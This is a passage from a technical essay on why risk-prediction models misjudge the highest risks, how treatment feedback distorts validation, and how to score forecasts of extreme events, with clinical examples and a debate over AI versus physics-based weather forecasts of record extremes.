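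The same model can also be miscalibrated in different ways at different hospitals. Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, applied three models based on one US children's hospital to 835,169 discharges from 47 others. The model for children with a recent earlier admission had adequate calibration at 3 of the 47 hospitals, and the other two models at 9 each. Carroll and colleagues plotted the first model's calibration curve for four hospitals. The model underestimated the higher risks at one, underestimated risk across the whole range at another, was accurate at a third and overestimated the higher risks at the fourth. They judged calibration by testing whether the slope differed from 1 and the intercept from 0. With about 16,000 discharges at a typical hospital, such tests can detect quite small errors, so the counts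 may overstate the problem.

In *Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk*, Smith, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed ten models for Australian patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive lung disease. The models predicted hospitalisation or death from COPD over one to five years, separately for women and men. On patients from the last five years of the data, all ten calibration slopes were above 1, from 1.17 to 1.66. The mortality models ranked patients very well, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90. Their predictions were accurate below 10% but underestimated the risk from 10% upward.

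The hospitalisation models overestimated risk, although their slopes were also above 1. The point where the curve crosses the diagonal depends on the intercept as well as the slope. For example, the models for death within five years among men and hospitalisation within one year among women have almost identical slopes, 1.48 and 1.44. Assuming that Smith and colleagues estimated the slope and intercept in one regression, which fits the curves they describe, a prediction of 30% corresponds to a risk of about 45% in the first model and about 15% in the second.

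These few studies can't show which error is more common, but they are enough to reject the claim that models systematically set their highest predictions too low. The claim holds up better for the cases with the highest *true* risk, and one model can make both errors at once. Model C's predictions of 70% for cases with the warning sign are 25 points too high. But it predicts only 1.606% for the 300 highest-risk cases without the sign, so its mean prediction for all 1,000 cases with a true risk of 60% is

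$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 1.606\% \approx 49.5\%,$$

which is 10.5 points too low. Overfitting exaggerates the risk of the cases that a model flags and does nothing for the dangerous ones that it misses.

### Missing information

The most common cause of this second kind of error is missing information, which makes the best available prediction an average over cases with the same inputs. An analyst who doesn't know the true risks can't detect this error by plotting it, and needs a check that uses only outcomes.

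One check is to look for an extra fact in the files of flagged cases. If 70 of 100 cases with the warning sign have a 60% risk and the other 30 have a 10% risk, a feature that separates the two groups will show about 42 outcomes among the 70 and about 3 among the 30. That difference is large enough to see in a small sample. Finding no such feature is weaker evidence against a missing fact, because the files may not record it either.

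Reading the files of unflagged people who had the outcome is misleading unless the analyst also reads the files of similar people who did not. Of the 1,590 events among cases without the sign, 940 happen to people with a true risk of 1% and 470 to people with a risk of 10%. Only 180, or 11%, happen to people with a risk of 60%. Most of the files therefore describe people who were unlucky, and a reader who knows the outcome can find an apparent warning in almost any of them. Comparing them with the files of unflagged people without the outcome makes real warnings stand out, because only about one in 800 of those people had a 60% risk.

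### Shrinkage from regularisation

Regularisation is a standard defence against overfitting. It adds a penalty for large coefficients to the quantity that the training procedure minimises. For a logistic regression with one yes-or-no predictor $x$, coefficient $\beta$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the procedure minimises

$$-\ln L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta^2, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad \sum_i x_i\,(y_i - p_i) = \lambda\beta,$$

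where $L$ is the likelihood of the observed outcomes. The left side is the number of events that the model fails to predict among cases with $x = 1$. Without a penalty it is zero. With one, the model always predicts too few events in the group that it considers most dangerous. The intercept normally carries no penalty, so the total number of predicted events stays correct and the missing ones reappear among the low-risk cases.

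Model B has this form. It predicts 200 too few events among the cases with the sign, and its coefficient is 2.90, compared with 3.91 for Model A. A penalty of $\lambda \approx 69$ would turn Model A into Model B. With ten times as much data, the same penalty would give a prediction of about 42%, because the evidence grows with the sample while the penalty stays fixed.

The best sign of shrinkage is a calibration slope above 1 on the training data. An unpenalised regression has a slope of 1 there, and a penalty raises it by keeping the predictions closer to the average than the best fit would. The analyst can confirm the cause by refitting with a weaker penalty. If the highest predictions rise and the slope on held-out data moves towards 1, the original penalty was too strong. If the held-out slope falls below 1, the original penalty was preventing overfitting.

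Shrinkage may explain why the Australian COPD models underestimated the highest risks. Smith and colleagues used an elastic net, which penalises both the absolute and the squared size of the coefficients. They chose the strongest penalty whose cross-validation error was within one standard deviation of the lowest error. This rule favours simple models but adds some shrinkage. The models ranked new patients about as well as the training patients, so there was little overfitting left to prevent. But the test patients came from later years, so changes in care or in the kind of patient could also have contributed. Calibration slopes on the training data would help separate the two explanations.

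### Too simple a model, or too few extreme cases

A model can underestimate the highest risks even when it has the right predictors, because it combines them too simply. Ordinary logistic regression adds up the predictors' effects on the log-odds scale, so it misses combinations that are much more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose that cases in a second simulated population of 100,000 can have either or both of two warning signs. Cases with only one sign have a 5% risk, and cases with both have a 60% risk. The third column of the table gives the predictions of a logistic regression with one coefficient for each sign and no term for the combination. The last column is for the discussion of averaging below.

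| Signs present | Cases | True risk | Logistic regression without a combined term | Average of two one-sign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| One | 10,000 | 5% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Both | 1,000 | 60% | 46% | 14% |

The regression underestimates risk by 14 points for the most dangerous cases and overestimates it by almost 3 points for the middle group. Its calibration slope is still exactly 1 because the coefficients were not penalised. This kind of error shows up as a calibration curve that bends away from the diagonal at the top while the slope looks normal. To check for it, the analyst can add the combined term, or a curved term for a continuous predictor, and see whether the bend disappears on held-out data.

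Such errors are harder to avoid when extreme cases are rare. If the population contained 100 cases, only one would have both signs, and no method could learn what the combination means. Some algorithms then pool extreme cases with others. A decision tree, for example, divides cases into groups and predicts each group's event rate, and analysts often set a minimum group size to prevent overfitting. If the smallest allowed group contains 1,000 cases at 60% and 4,000 at 10%, the tree predicts 20% for all of them. This is the correct rate for the group, so the calibration curve stays on the diagonal. The problem then looks like missing information, although the data contained the information and the tree didn't use it. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the readmission models, which used only four to seven predictors and converted continuous ones into categories.

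Retraining on random subsets of increasing size helps show whether the highest risks are underestimated because the training data contain too few extreme cases or because the model's form is unsuitable. More extreme cases would help if the gap between predicted and observed risk in the highest-risk group keeps shrinking as the sample grows, but more data of the same kind won't help if the gap levels off.

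### Averaging several models

Analysts often average the predictions of several models because the average usually has a lower overall error than a typical single model. But when the models are well calibrated, their average is not extreme enough. In the table's last column, one model uses only the first sign and the other uses only the second. Each is perfectly calibrated on its own, predicting 14.2% when its sign is present and 1.2% when it is absent. When both signs are present, both models predict 14.2%, so their average is also 14.2%. Two independent signs should raise the estimate above what either gives alone, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two predictions.

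The result holds for any set of perfectly calibrated models $p_1, \dots, p_m$ with average $\bar p$. Calibration implies that each model's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. Therefore the straight-line slope of the outcome on the averaged prediction is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar p, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(p_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)} \ge 1.$$

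When models disagree, the average of their predictions varies less than each model's predictions do, which pushes the calibration slope above 1, to about 1.8 in the example. Copies of one network that differ only in their random starting weights tend to agree closely, so averaging them reduces the spread only a little. Averaging reduces the spread most for models that use different information, which are also the ones most worth combining.

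To check whether averaging several models causes the underestimation, the analyst computes the calibration slope for each model and for the average. If the models' slopes are near 1 and the average's slope is clearly higher, averaging is responsible. If the models are overfitted, with slopes below 1, averaging moderates their overly extreme predictions and may improve calibration.

### A changed event rate

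A model trained on a population with a lower event rate will underestimate risk in a population with a higher one. Suppose that the odds of the outcome double for everybody, perhaps because a disease has become more common. The risk of cases with the warning sign rises from 45% to 62%, and the risk of the others from 1.6% to 3.2%. Model A still predicts the old figures. It now underestimates everyone's risk, but people notice the 17-point gap at the top. On log-odds axes, the calibration curve runs parallel to the diagonal and 0.69 above it, so the slope is still 1 and only the intercept has changed.

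A higher event rate doesn't always make a model underestimate risk. If twice as many cases in the new population have the sign, and the sign indicates the same risk as before, there are more events but Model A's predictions remain correct. *Calibration* describes a model for blocked coronary arteries developed with data from 18 centres where 31% of patients had the condition. When other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did, it overestimated risk, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Comparing the new event rate with the average prediction for the new cases is therefore more useful than comparing it with the old event rate.

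### Undercounted outcomes

Errors in the outcome records are harder to detect because they affect training and testing alike. Suppose the records capture three-quarters of events at every level of risk. Among the 1,000 cases with the warning sign, they contain about 338 events instead of 450. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 34%, and its calibration curve on other records from the same system follows the diagonal. A programme with a threshold of 40% would not act on these cases, although their true risk is 45%. The model underestimates every risk by a quarter, which is about 11 percentage points for these cases and 0.4 for the rest.

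Unrecorded outcomes could affect the readmission models. Carroll and colleagues counted a readmission only if the child returned to the same hospital, so a child readmitted elsewhere was counted as not readmitted. If that happens more in some cities than in others, it could also explain part of the variation between hospitals. The Australian team had state-wide records from public hospitals, which reduces the problem, although stays in private hospitals would presumably still be missing.

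To check for unrecorded outcomes, an analyst can trace flagged cases with no recorded event through a second source, such as a death register, an insurer's records or a phone call. In the example, about 17 of every 100 such cases would have had the outcome, compared with about 0.4 of every 100 unflagged cases. Tracing unflagged cases would therefore find far fewer missed outcomes for the same effort.

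An outcome definition can also be too broad. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, discusses models that predict "death or intensive care". Such a model gives a high risk both to patients in danger of dying and to the kinds of patients doctors prioritised for intensive care beds in the past.

### Treatment of flagged people

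A successful programme changes the outcomes that analysts later use to judge its model. Suppose a programme uses Model A with a threshold of 30%, and its intervention halves the risk. Among the 1,000 flagged cases, 225 have the outcome instead of 450. The next calibration curve shows a predicted risk of 45% and an observed frequency of 22.5%, so a well-calibrated model appears to overestimate risk twofold. If the programme had used Model B with a threshold of 20%, the prediction of 25% would have appeared nearly correct.

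Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* that treatment distorts validation whenever a model is meant to predict risk without treatment and the validation data include treated people. The distortion is greatest when doctors selectively treat high-risk people, because treatment then brings their observed risks closer to everyone else's. This also makes the model look worse at ranking people by risk.

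Retraining the model on the programme's first year turns the misleading curve into a real error, because the model then predicts 22.5% for cases with the warning sign, which is below the threshold. The programme stops intervening, and the next year 450 of them have the outcome. Retraining on that year restores the 45% prediction. If the programme always retrains on the latest year, it will intervene in these cases one year and not the next.

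When the strength of the intervention depends on the score, the predictions can instead settle at a wrong value. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) gives the example of a person with a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated. The score may stabilise at about 30%, because that score leads to a milder intervention than someone with a 50% untreated risk should get, and the milder intervention lowers the person's risk to 30%. The score then matches the outcomes, so updating the model on them does not correct it.

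The problem arises in practice with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see its third version, and may have acted on it, when the fourth was due to replace it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that standard updating methods were mostly developed on research databases, where feedback from a tool's use is absent, and that updating a deployed tool using its own results may remove useful signals.

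### Estimating the risk without treatment

In simulations, Pajouheshnia and colleagues found that correcting for treatment by excluding everyone who received it gave correct results only when treatment was random. When doctors mostly treat high-risk people, this leaves too few of them in the sample to assess calibration well at the highest risks.

Inverse weighting, also used when sampling by predicted risk, can compensate for the effect of treatment. The analyst estimates each person's chance of treatment from their recorded features, drops the treated people, and weights the rest by the inverse of their chance of remaining untreated. The method gave correct results in the simulations when treatment depended moderately on risk. It failed when an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, or when some people had no chance of remaining untreated. The second failure is unavoidable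 when a programme treats everyone above its threshold, because there are no untreated people above the threshold to weight.

Withholding the score from some people at random is more reliable. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes calculating no score for a random sample of the population, so that analysts can observe their risk without score-driven intervention. In the example, withholding the score from a random tenth of the population leaves 100 cases with the warning sign unprotected, and about 22 more of them have the outcome. Analysts can then estimate the untreated frequency to within about 10 percentage points. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how well the intervention works, which may also be unknown.

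*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not. Those without the model provide a comparison group whose care it did not influence. The trials also measure whether the model helps patients, but they are expensive and can take years. Another approach is to train a model to predict the outcome under each possible treatment. This makes clear which risk the model predicts, but ideally needs data from randomised trials.

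### When a prediction causes the outcome

Feedback works in the opposite direction if a high predicted risk leads people to withhold help. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients don't receive it and die, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance of survival. That prediction is well calibrated, but it reflects the hospital's rule as much as the patients' condition.

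The neurocritical care model may have a similar flaw. Some deaths in its data followed decisions to withdraw life support, and Cheng and colleagues could not separate these from other deaths using the records. They caution that the model may partly reproduce past decisions. At its chosen cut-off, about 70% of the patients it flagged in the second database survived, so they oppose using it alone to justify limiting treatment.

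These feedback effects change what good calibration means once a model is in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. If a prevention programme works, flagged people should have the outcome less often than their predicted untreated risk implies.

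### New treatments since a model's development

Better care can lower observed risks even if no doctor consults the model. The International IgA Nephropathy Prediction Tool estimates the risk that a patient with IgA nephropathy, an immune disease of the kidneys, will lose half their kidney function or develop kidney failure. Its development data came mostly from patients who had biopsies around 2006. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the tool to 677 patients in Beijing who had taken newer drugs. The calibration slopes were about 0.5, and the tool overestimated five-year risk in all but the lowest of the four risk groups.

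Shen and colleagues see this as evidence that the new drugs work, which is plausible, but the way patients were selected could also explain it. The study included only patients with at least 12 months of kidney measurements after starting a new drug, and half started the drug more than 1.4 years after their biopsy. People whose kidneys failed early were therefore unlikely to enter the study, which would lower the observed risk even if the drugs did nothing.

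*PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* (Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of PREDICT, a tool that doctors use to choose treatment after breast cancer surgery. Among Swedish women aged 40 or under, both versions were accurate for predicted risks below about 20%, but version 2.2 overestimated ten-year mortality in high-risk patients by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. The average gap between predicted and observed ten-year mortality fell from 9.8 points with version 2.2 to 5.1 with version 3.0, which uses more recent estimates of treatment effects. Lundgren and colleagues note that only 2% of the patients in the original development data were under 35. A shortage of relevant cases can evidently lead to overestimates as well as underestimates.

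Whether to lower such predictions depends on how doctors will use them. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that a model that ignores later treatment estimates the risk under whatever care the patients in its training data received. If every patient now receives a new drug, the lower risk is the right one to tell them. If doctors use the model to decide who should receive the drug, they need the risk without it, and recalibrating to treated patients would make the people who benefit most appear not to need it.

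### Which causes to check first

Each cause leaves a different trace, although several may be present at once.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Calibration curve on the diagonal, error plot too low at the top | Collect extra facts on flagged cases and on matched samples with and without the outcome |
| Regularisation | Slope above 1 even on the training data | Refit with a weaker penalty |
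| Too simple a model | Normal slope, but the curve bends upward at the top | Add combined or curved terms |
| Too few extreme cases | Gap at the top shrinks as the training sample grows | Refit on subsets of increasing size |
| Averaging | Slope near 1 for each model, higher for the average | Compute the slopes separately |
| Changed event rate | Curve parallel to the diagonal on log-odds axes | Compare the average prediction with the recent event rate |
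| Undercounted outcomes | None in the model's own records | Trace flagged cases without a recorded event |
| Treatment of flagged people | Observed rate falls above the threshold after the programme starts, but not below it | Compare with a random group that has no scores |

The analyst should start with the outcome records and the effects of treatment, because every other check compares predictions with recorded outcomes. In the example where treatment makes Model B look accurate, a search for shrinkage would find no problem in the programme's own data. The event rate comes next, since a single comparison of averages largely answers the question. After that, the slope on the training data distinguishes shrinkage and averaging from an unsuitable model form. The analyst should check for missing information last. Some information is almost always missing, so finding a gap doesn't rule out the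 other causes, and collecting new facts usually costs more than refitting a model.

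## Scoring models on extreme cases

After finding a likely cause and refitting the model, an analyst has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. The Brier score is little help, since the scores of Models A and B differ by only 0.0004. Computing the score only on the cases in which the harm happened does not solve this, because the model that exaggerates risk the most then gets the best score.

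### The forecaster's dilemma

In the example population, 2,040 of the 100,000 cases have the outcome. On those 2,040 cases, a model that predicts 100% for every case has a perfect Brier score of 0. Model A scores about 0.82, because 1,590 of them lack the warning sign and it predicts 1.606% for such cases. Even a forecaster who knew every true risk would score 0.70. Over all 100,000 cases, the model that always predicts 100% scores 0.98 and Model A scores 0.018.

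A case with true risk $q$ and predicted risk $p$ adds $q(1-p)^2$ on average to the total over bad outcomes. Whatever $q$ is, this is smallest when $p$ is 100%. The full Brier score also includes $(1-q)p^2$, which penalizes exaggerated risks. That term comes entirely from the cases without bad outcomes, which the analyst dropped.

Keeping the harmless cases but giving them less weight only softens the problem. If each event counts $w$ times as much as a non-event, the expected score of a case is

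$$w\,q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2, \quad \text{which is lowest at} \quad p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

With $w = 10$, the best prediction for a case with a true risk of 10% is 53%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or economic growth. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, each the sum of a signal and larger random noise. One forecaster knew the signal and predicted it exactly. Another, the "extremist", also knew the signal but always added 2.5. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the first forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist.

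The dilemma matters outside statistics because disasters draw public attention to forecasts. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight. A single catastrophe is weak evidence of either group's skill because it leaves out all the occasions when nothing happened. If people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, forecasters can do well by always predicting one.

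An analyst can still score models on a subset of cases, as long as the selection uses only information available before the outcome. Scoring two models on all patients over 80, or on all cases with the warning sign, doesn't reward exaggeration. Both models need to be scored on the same cases, though, because a model scored only on the cases it flagged can look better by flagging only the easy ones.

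### Scores for one threshold or a range of thresholds

The alternative is to keep every case and concentrate on part of the risk scale. The simplest such score uses a single action threshold $t$ and charges for each wrong decision:

$$\ell_t(p, y) = \begin{cases} 1-t & \text{if } y = 1 \text{ and } p \le t \quad \text{(a miss)} \\ t & \text{if } y = 0 \text{ and } p > t \quad \text{(a false alarm)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

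Averaged over all thresholds, these penalties give half the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) shows that this loss always ranks models in the same order as net benefit at the same threshold. It is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, because predictions other than the true risk can score equally well. At a threshold of 30%, predictions of 31% and 99% lead to the same decision and get the same score.

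A threshold-weighted score averages this loss over several thresholds:

$$S_w(p, y) = \int_0^1 w(t)\,\ell_t(p, y)\,dt,$$

where the weight $w(t)$ is large at thresholds that matter and small or zero elsewhere. Any proper score that gives perfect predictions a penalty of zero has this form for some choice of $w$, and it is strictly proper if and only if the weight is positive at essentially every threshold. The analyst has to choose the weight before seeing the outcomes, since a weight that depends on them would bring the dilemma back.

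Zhu and colleagues recommend weights that reflect how much reasonable thresholds vary. Younger cancer patients may have more to gain from aggressive surgery, so their threshold might be 10% and older patients' 20%. A predicted risk of 15% would then justify surgery only for the younger patients. They compare two bell-shaped weights, both peaking at a threshold of 12.5%, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. The narrower one suits a population of similar patients, and the wider one suits a mixed population or an analyst who isn't sure how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

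The table shows several scores for the example. The losses are totals per 100,000 cases, and the last two columns weight every threshold in the range equally.

| Forecast | Brier score, events only | Brier score, all cases | Loss at a 30% threshold | Average loss, thresholds of 20–40% | Average loss, thresholds above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everybody | 0 | 0.9796 | 29,388 | 29,388 | 63,674 |
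| Every true risk | 0.70 | 0.0162 | 1,128 | 1,128 | 650 |
| Model A | 0.82 | 0.0181 | 1,278 | 1,278 | 698 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.0185 | 1,428 | 1,372 | 714 |
| Model C | 0.77 | 0.0187 | 1,278 | 1,278 | 743 |

Model B's Brier score is only 2% worse than Model A's, but its average loss is 7% worse over thresholds of 20–40% and 12% worse at exactly 30%. Model B's useless predictions at the 30% threshold show up more clearly when the score weights a narrower range of thresholds around it.

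Weighting only a narrow range of thresholds also hides more of a model's errors. Model C overestimates the risk of cases with the warning sign, but its loss over thresholds of 20–40% is identical to Model A's, so the score does not reflect the harm Model C does at 50%. Weighting all thresholds above 30% captures this error, but Model C then scores worse than Model B, although it is more useful at 30%. No weight is right for every programme, so the choice should depend on the decisions the model will inform.

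Concentrating the weight on extreme cases can also waste data. Lerch and colleagues point out that there are theoretical reasons to prefer the ordinary logarithmic score when testing whether two forecasts differ in quality. This score is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to what happened. It makes sense to report it or the ordinary Brier score beside a weighted one. The net reclassification index and the integrated discrimination improvement, two common measures of whether a new biomarker helps, are best avoided. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that they are not proper, so a worse model can appear better.

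### Scoring forecasts of severity

Many harms come in degrees. A hot day may be one degree or five degrees above the previous record, and a hospital stay may last two days or forty. A forecast then has to be a whole probability distribution, which $F(z)$ describes as the predicted chance that the outcome will be at most $z$. The standard score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible cutoff $z$. The threshold-weighted version counts only cutoffs above some extreme level $t$:

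$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_t^\infty \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold here is a level of the outcome, such as 40°C, whereas the action thresholds above are levels of predicted risk.

The forecast in the earlier weather example was a normal distribution around 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the local record is 40°C and the temperature reaches 43°C, the score above the record is about 1.45°C. If the temperature stays at or below 40°C, the score is about 0.60°C, whether the day was mild or just short of the record. The forecast is therefore penalized for predicting a record that did not occur, and an analyst who scores only the record days misses this penalty.

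Two forecasts with the same probabilities above 40°C get the same tail score even if one of them is absurd at lower temperatures, so Van Velthoven and colleagues also report the ordinary CRPS. A good tail score can also come mostly from days that did not break the record, so they split each score into the contributions from record-breaking days and from all other days.

Every score of this kind can miss errors in the extreme tail. Suppose a forecast is exactly right up to a level that the outcome exceeds once in a million cases, and badly wrong beyond it. Its expected score will be almost the same as that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper score there are forecasts with the wrong tail behaviour whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible. Allen, Koh and colleagues show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2025)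 that combining several scores doesn't solve this problem.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail directly. Their method asks whether outcomes above a high level $t$ occur as often as forecast, and whether they are as severe as forecast when they do occur. The first check is the occurrence ratio,

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_i \bigl(1 - F_i(t)\bigr)},$$

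which divides the number of extreme events by the number that the forecasts implied. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts underestimate how often extremes happen. For the second check, the analyst takes each outcome $y_i$ above $t$ and computes

$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)}.$$

The value $z$ is the outcome's position within the forecast for extreme events. With the 41°C forecast and a record of 40°C, a temperature of 43°C gives $z = 0.97$, because 97% of the forecast probability above 40°C lies below 43°C. If the forecasts of severity are right, the values of $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up near 1, the extremes are worse than forecast.

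The diagnostic plot combines both checks. For each $u$ between 0 and 1, it shows the number of extreme outcomes with $z_i \le u$, divided by the number of extremes the forecasts implied. The curve of a tail-calibrated forecast follows the diagonal. The curve's height at $u = 1$ is the occurrence ratio. If the forecasts implied 100 days of heavy rain and 150 occurred, with the severities forecast correctly, the plot is a straight line rising to 1.5. If 100 occurred but most were heavier than forecast, the curve stays below the diagonal and then climbs steeply to 1.

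Both checks are necessary. A forecast that gives every extreme outcome twice its true probability has the right severities but the wrong frequency. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster who gets the frequency right on average but whose predictions of severity are unrelated to the day being forecast, so the largest outcomes are always unexpected. In theory, the curve should approach the diagonal as the threshold $t$ rises towards the largest possible outcome, but in practice the analyst draws it for a few high thresholds and stops where too few events remain.

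Errors can cancel out in the occurrence ratio, as they can in mean calibration. For a yes-or-no harm, there is no severity to check, and the ratio is observed events divided by predicted events. In the example, it is exactly 1 for Model A, Model B and a prediction of 2.04% for everybody. Grouping the cases by information available in advance reveals these errors. Among cases with the warning sign, Model B's ratio is $450/250 = 1.8$, and among the others it is 0.89. Allen and colleagues recommend the same kind of grouping. In one of their simulations, a forecaster who ignores current information and always issues the long-run distribution passes the overall test but fails it within groups.

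Allen and colleagues' case study uses 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts come from the European weather centre's ensemble, a set of 51 simulations with slightly different starting states. If none of the 51 exceeds a given amount of rain, the raw forecast gives a zero chance of exceeding it. The study compared the raw forecasts with a smoothed version and two statistical corrections. One correction assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, a common choice, and the other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows for more very heavy rain.

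They checked thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the wettest 3%, 1% and 0.5% of days. The raw forecasts were badly calibrated in the tail, and worse at higher thresholds. The logistic correction made the forecasts much better calibrated overall, but its tails were too light, so it still underestimated heavy rain. The extreme value version was well calibrated overall and nearly so in the tail. However, the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so choosing by CRPS alone would have favored the forecast that was unreliable for heavy rain.

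Formal tests rejected the extreme value version's severity forecasts at 5 mm and raised doubts about them at 10 mm. They raised no such doubts at 15 mm, but the evidence against its forecast frequency of heavy rain there was borderline. The tests treat each station and day as independent, which is doubtful when one storm crosses many stations.

### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

The problem of how to score extremes also underlies a dispute over whether AI weather models can predict events beyond their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value for the same place and calendar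 month in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each combination of grid cell and time counts separately, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records.

Over all land cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially short lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, mainly because their forecasts were too mild. They also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have an implicit "soft cap" near the most extreme values in the training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*,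 Zhang explains that models based on the laws of physics don't have this limit.

Zhang and colleagues ran several checks to guard against the forecaster's dilemma. Errors over all cases showed no sign that HRES was simply exaggerating. When they plotted precision (the share of forecast records that happened) against recall (the share of actual records that were forecast) for a range of cutoffs, HRES did better than all three AI models. They also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome, and HRES still had smaller errors. The main result held in 2018 as well as 2020, across seasons and climate zones, and for operational versions of two AI models. Whatever its cause, the AI models' shortfall on records would have affected anyone who issued warnings from these single-number forecasts.

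### Objections to the comparison

Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute the cause. As the derivation for the error plot showed, even an ideal forecast of the mean falls short on days selected for extreme outcomes, and the shortfall tends to grow with the cutoff. AI models that issue a single number often learn by minimising squared error, which makes their output a forecast of the mean, so their shortfall should grow with the cutoff whether or not they can extrapolate. A model that minimises absolute error forecasts the median instead, and it falls short on extreme days for the same reason. Both kinds should also predict fewer records than occur, because the mean or median of the possible outcomes rarely exceeds a record that only a few of them would break.

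Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, write that HRES is one simulation of a possible future, with realistic peaks, while a model trained on squared error outputs an average, which smooths out the peaks. They conclude that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

This explains the AI models' shortfall better than it explains HRES's advantage. Suppose an ideal AI model forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, and HRES is a random draw from them. On days selected for record heat, the draw would fall short by the same amount as the mean, on average, and its mean squared error would be larger because of its added variation. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of records, whereas a random draw would be above it about half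 the time. HRES must therefore have had better information than the ensemble mean about those days, run warmer in general, or shared errors with the data used to check it.

The last possibility is hard to rule out, because Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and checked the standard AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting state, HRES-fc0. As described earlier, the ranking on observed heat records reverses when the reference changes. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same reversal in checks that don't select cases by outcome. On the heat records that both GraphCast and HRES had forecast two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error against ERA5 was 1.07°C and HRES's was 1.31°C. Against HRES-fc0, GraphCast's was 1.09°C and HRES's was 0.90°C. Combined scores for precision and recall were better for the AI models on ERA5 heat records, but better for HRES on HRES-fc0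 heat records.

The wind results support Zhang and colleagues most strongly. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models, regardless of which dataset was used to define the records or to measure the errors. But when an AI model and HRES had both forecast a wind record, the AI model did better against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid than Zhang and colleagues, so their study is not an exact replication.

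### Tests of AI ensembles

A fairer test of extrapolation is whether a model gives record-breaking weather a sensible probability, which requires an ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They used records from 1979 to 2021 and scored the forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better for heat beyond the record and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

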